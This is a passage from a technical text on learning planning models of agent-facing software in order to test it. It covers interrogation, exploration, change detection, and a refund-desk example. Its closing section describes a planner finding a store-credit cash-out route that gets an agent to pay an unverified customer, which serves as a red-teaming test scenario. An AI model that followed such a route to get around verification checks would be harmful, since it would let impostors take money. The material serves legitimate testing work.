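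The optimistic model can rule out actions that are possible, so it isn't truly permissive. It separates accepted from rejected numeric values with straight boundaries that may be slightly off, and in Farmland it allowed only 83 per cent of the possible actions. If a planner finds no plan with this model, the task may still have a solution.

A tester can use the safe model to generate tasks that the agent should be able to complete, and the permissive model to generate guesses about what the system might allow. At the refund desk, the permissive model produces a one-step plan to refund an unverified customer. If the plan works in replay, the software doesn't enforce verification, and only the agent's judgement can prevent a refund to an impostor. If the software rejects the refund, the tester has learned a rule that the software enforces.

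### Repair by asking questions

Each such replay is effectively a query to the system. Several learning methods use deliberately chosen queries instead of relying on the logs to contain the needed information.

*Asking the Right Questions* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2021) introduced the Agent Interrogation Algorithm, which uses a planner to choose questions for an agent. Each question consists of a start state and a plan, and the agent answers with how many steps of the plan worked and which state resulted. For example, if the plan is to load the same package into a truck twice, a robot might answer that only the first step worked.

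The algorithm settles one detail of the model at a time, such as whether "verified" is a precondition of a refund.

1. It writes one version of the model for each possibility: the fact must be true, must be false or doesn't matter.
2. It takes two versions and builds a planning problem whose goal is to make them disagree. An action is available if either version allows it. The planner reaches the goal when only one version allows the next action, or when the two predict different states.
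3. It runs the resulting plan in a simulator and discards any version that predicted the wrong outcome.
4. If the plan fails before it reaches the point of disagreement, the algorithm looks for a similar state in which the failed action works, and changes facts one at a time to find the ones that matter.

One question is enough to tell whether the refund desk's software requires verification. The question's start state has an unverified customer and an order not yet refunded, and its plan is a single refund.

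Discarding versions early saves a great deal of work, because even two actions and five facts allow about 280 million models. In ten benchmark domains, the algorithm needed between 17 questions (for Gripper) and 535 (for Freecell). Verma and colleagues prove that it always ends with models equivalent to the true one. They also gave random traces to FAMA, the planning-based learner from the first section. FAMA sometimes came close to the correct model sooner, but its accuracy kept rising and falling as more traces arrived, so a user couldn't tell when to stop.

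The proof assumes a deterministic simulator, complete states and a vocabulary that can express the true model. A tester also has to choose whether to query the agent or the software. Verma and colleagues query the agent because they want to learn what it can do. If a tester asked a cautious refund agent to pay an unverified customer, it would refuse, and "verified" would again become a precondition in the model. To learn what the software enforces, the tester has to call the refund tool directly.

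### Random and selective exploration

Grand and colleagues' system, AMLSI, tries random actions, records which ones fail and builds an automaton that accepts the successful sequences and rejects the others. It derives preconditions and effects from the automaton, then improves them with a search that adds or removes one at a time.

In each domain, AMLSI learned a model from 30 successful sequences and between about 1,000 and 5,700 failed ones. With complete, noise-free states, the planner solved every test problem in all seven domains. Grand and colleagues then hid three quarters of the facts and corrupted 20 per cent of the rest. The planner still solved at least 99 per cent of the problems in four domains, but only 60 per cent in Sokoban. It found a plan for 99 per cent of the Sokoban problems, so about two in five of those plans were wrong. With this much noise, replay is necessary even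 with a learner designed to handle it.

Most random attempts are wasted on actions whose outcome is already known. NOAM therefore prioritizes actions that the safe model doesn't allow but the optimistic model doesn't forbid. It applies one more check to numbers. Suppose the desk has accepted refunds of 20 and 80 euros and rejected one of 100. Trying 120 would reveal nothing new, because a linear rule that accepts both 80 and 120 must also accept 100. A refund of 90 euros could be accepted or rejected, so it is worth trying.

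Mordoch and colleagues measured the share of training problems that NOAM solved while it was still learning. Replacing random exploration with selective exploration raised this share from 24 to 75 per cent in Pogo and from 30 to 67 per cent in Sailing, but lowered it from 67 to 56 per cent in Rovers.

A plan made with the safe model contains only actions that are certain to work, so NOAM learns nothing from running it. In Rovers and Satellite, a version of NOAM that planned only with the optimistic model solved more problems than the full system, probably because its riskier plans also improved the model. Similarly, in testing, replaying 80 plans from a safe model confirms what the tester already knew, while every replay of a plan from a permissive model either yields a new scenario or corrects the model.

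When NOAM could not solve a problem, it explored until it had completed 100 successful steps or failed 50,000 times. Exploration on this scale needs a copy in which failures do no harm.

### When the system has changed

Logs can become out of date when the system they describe changes. *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents* (Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava, 2022) gives the example of a rover that could collect rock samples with a half-charged battery before an update but needs a full charge afterward. People who plan with the old model will send the rover on missions it can't complete.

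New logs reveal some changes but not others. If an update removes a restriction and someone then does what it used to prevent, the log will contain an action that the old model forbids. But if an update adds a restriction, the successful actions in the new log will all fit the old model. For example, the updated rover collects samples only with a full battery, which the old model already allowed.

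Replaying old scenarios has the opposite weakness. A plan that relied on the half-charged battery will now fail, so the tester will notice the lost ability. But making the system more permissive won't cause any old plan to fail. If an update accidentally removes the verification check from the refund software, every old plan will still work, and the tester may not learn that the agent is now the only safeguard. So a tester needs both new logs and old plans.

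DAAISy, the method Nayyar and colleagues propose, looks for lost abilities by comparing plan lengths. It assumes that the agent follows the shortest possible plan. If the old model allows a shorter plan than the one the agent followed, something in that shorter plan must have stopped working, and the method treats the first action where the two plans differ as suspect. It then resolves the suspect details much as the Agent Interrogation Algorithm does, and keeps the rest of the old model.

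This takes far fewer questions than starting again. The table shows averages for runs in which half of the model's details had changed. Each run began with a single trace of ten transitions. The last column shows how many questions the Agent Interrogation Algorithm needed to reach the same accuracy.

| Domain | Details in the model | Questions, DAAISy | Questions, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
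| Gripper | 20 | 6.5 | 15 |
| Miconic | 36 | 7.7 | 32 |
| Satellite | 50 | 9.0 | 34 |
| Blocksworld | 52 | 11.4 | 40 |
| Termes | 134 | 27.0 | 115 |
| Rovers | 402 | 61.0 | 316 |

The saving reduces accuracy, because DAAISy checks only details that an observation has made suspect and so misses any change that its short trace doesn't touch. Its models were nearly perfect in Gripper and Blocksworld when up to 40 per cent of the details had changed, but accuracy fell to about 50 per cent in the worst cases, when everything had changed. Comparing plan lengths also doesn't suit language-model agents, which often take longer routes than necessary for reasons unrelated to the system.

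*Action Model Learning based on Grammar Induction* (Grand, 2022) describes an incremental version of AMLSI that updates its model as new data arrive instead of learning it again from scratch. It too has been tested only on planning-competition benchmarks. After a real change, the tester also has to remove the outdated traces. Otherwise the log will contain the same action succeeding before the update and failing after it, and no single model can fit both.

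### Testing and learning in one loop

Testing can begin before the model is finished. In learning-based testing, software engineers alternate between learning and testing. They learn a model from the runs so far, search it for a sequence that violates a requirement, and try that sequence on the real system. If the violation occurs, they have found a fault. If it doesn't, the model was wrong at some point along the sequence, and they add the run to the data. They usually use automata and a model checker, but a permissive PDDL model and a planner can serve the same purposes.

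At the refund desk, the requirement might be that no money goes to an unverified customer. The planner first proposes a direct refund. If the software rejects it, "verified" becomes a precondition for a refund, and the planner searches again. It might then propose issuing store credit and paying it out in cash. If this works in the copy, the tester has found a sequence that the software doesn't block, and can write a scenario in which a customer without identification asks the agent for store credit and then asks to cash it out.

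If the planner has searched the whole permissive model and found no remaining route to a violation, the software prevents that violation, provided the model includes every relevant fact and action. In a large system, the tester will often run out of time before reaching that point. The planner's untried routes are the ones to replay first when more time becomes available.
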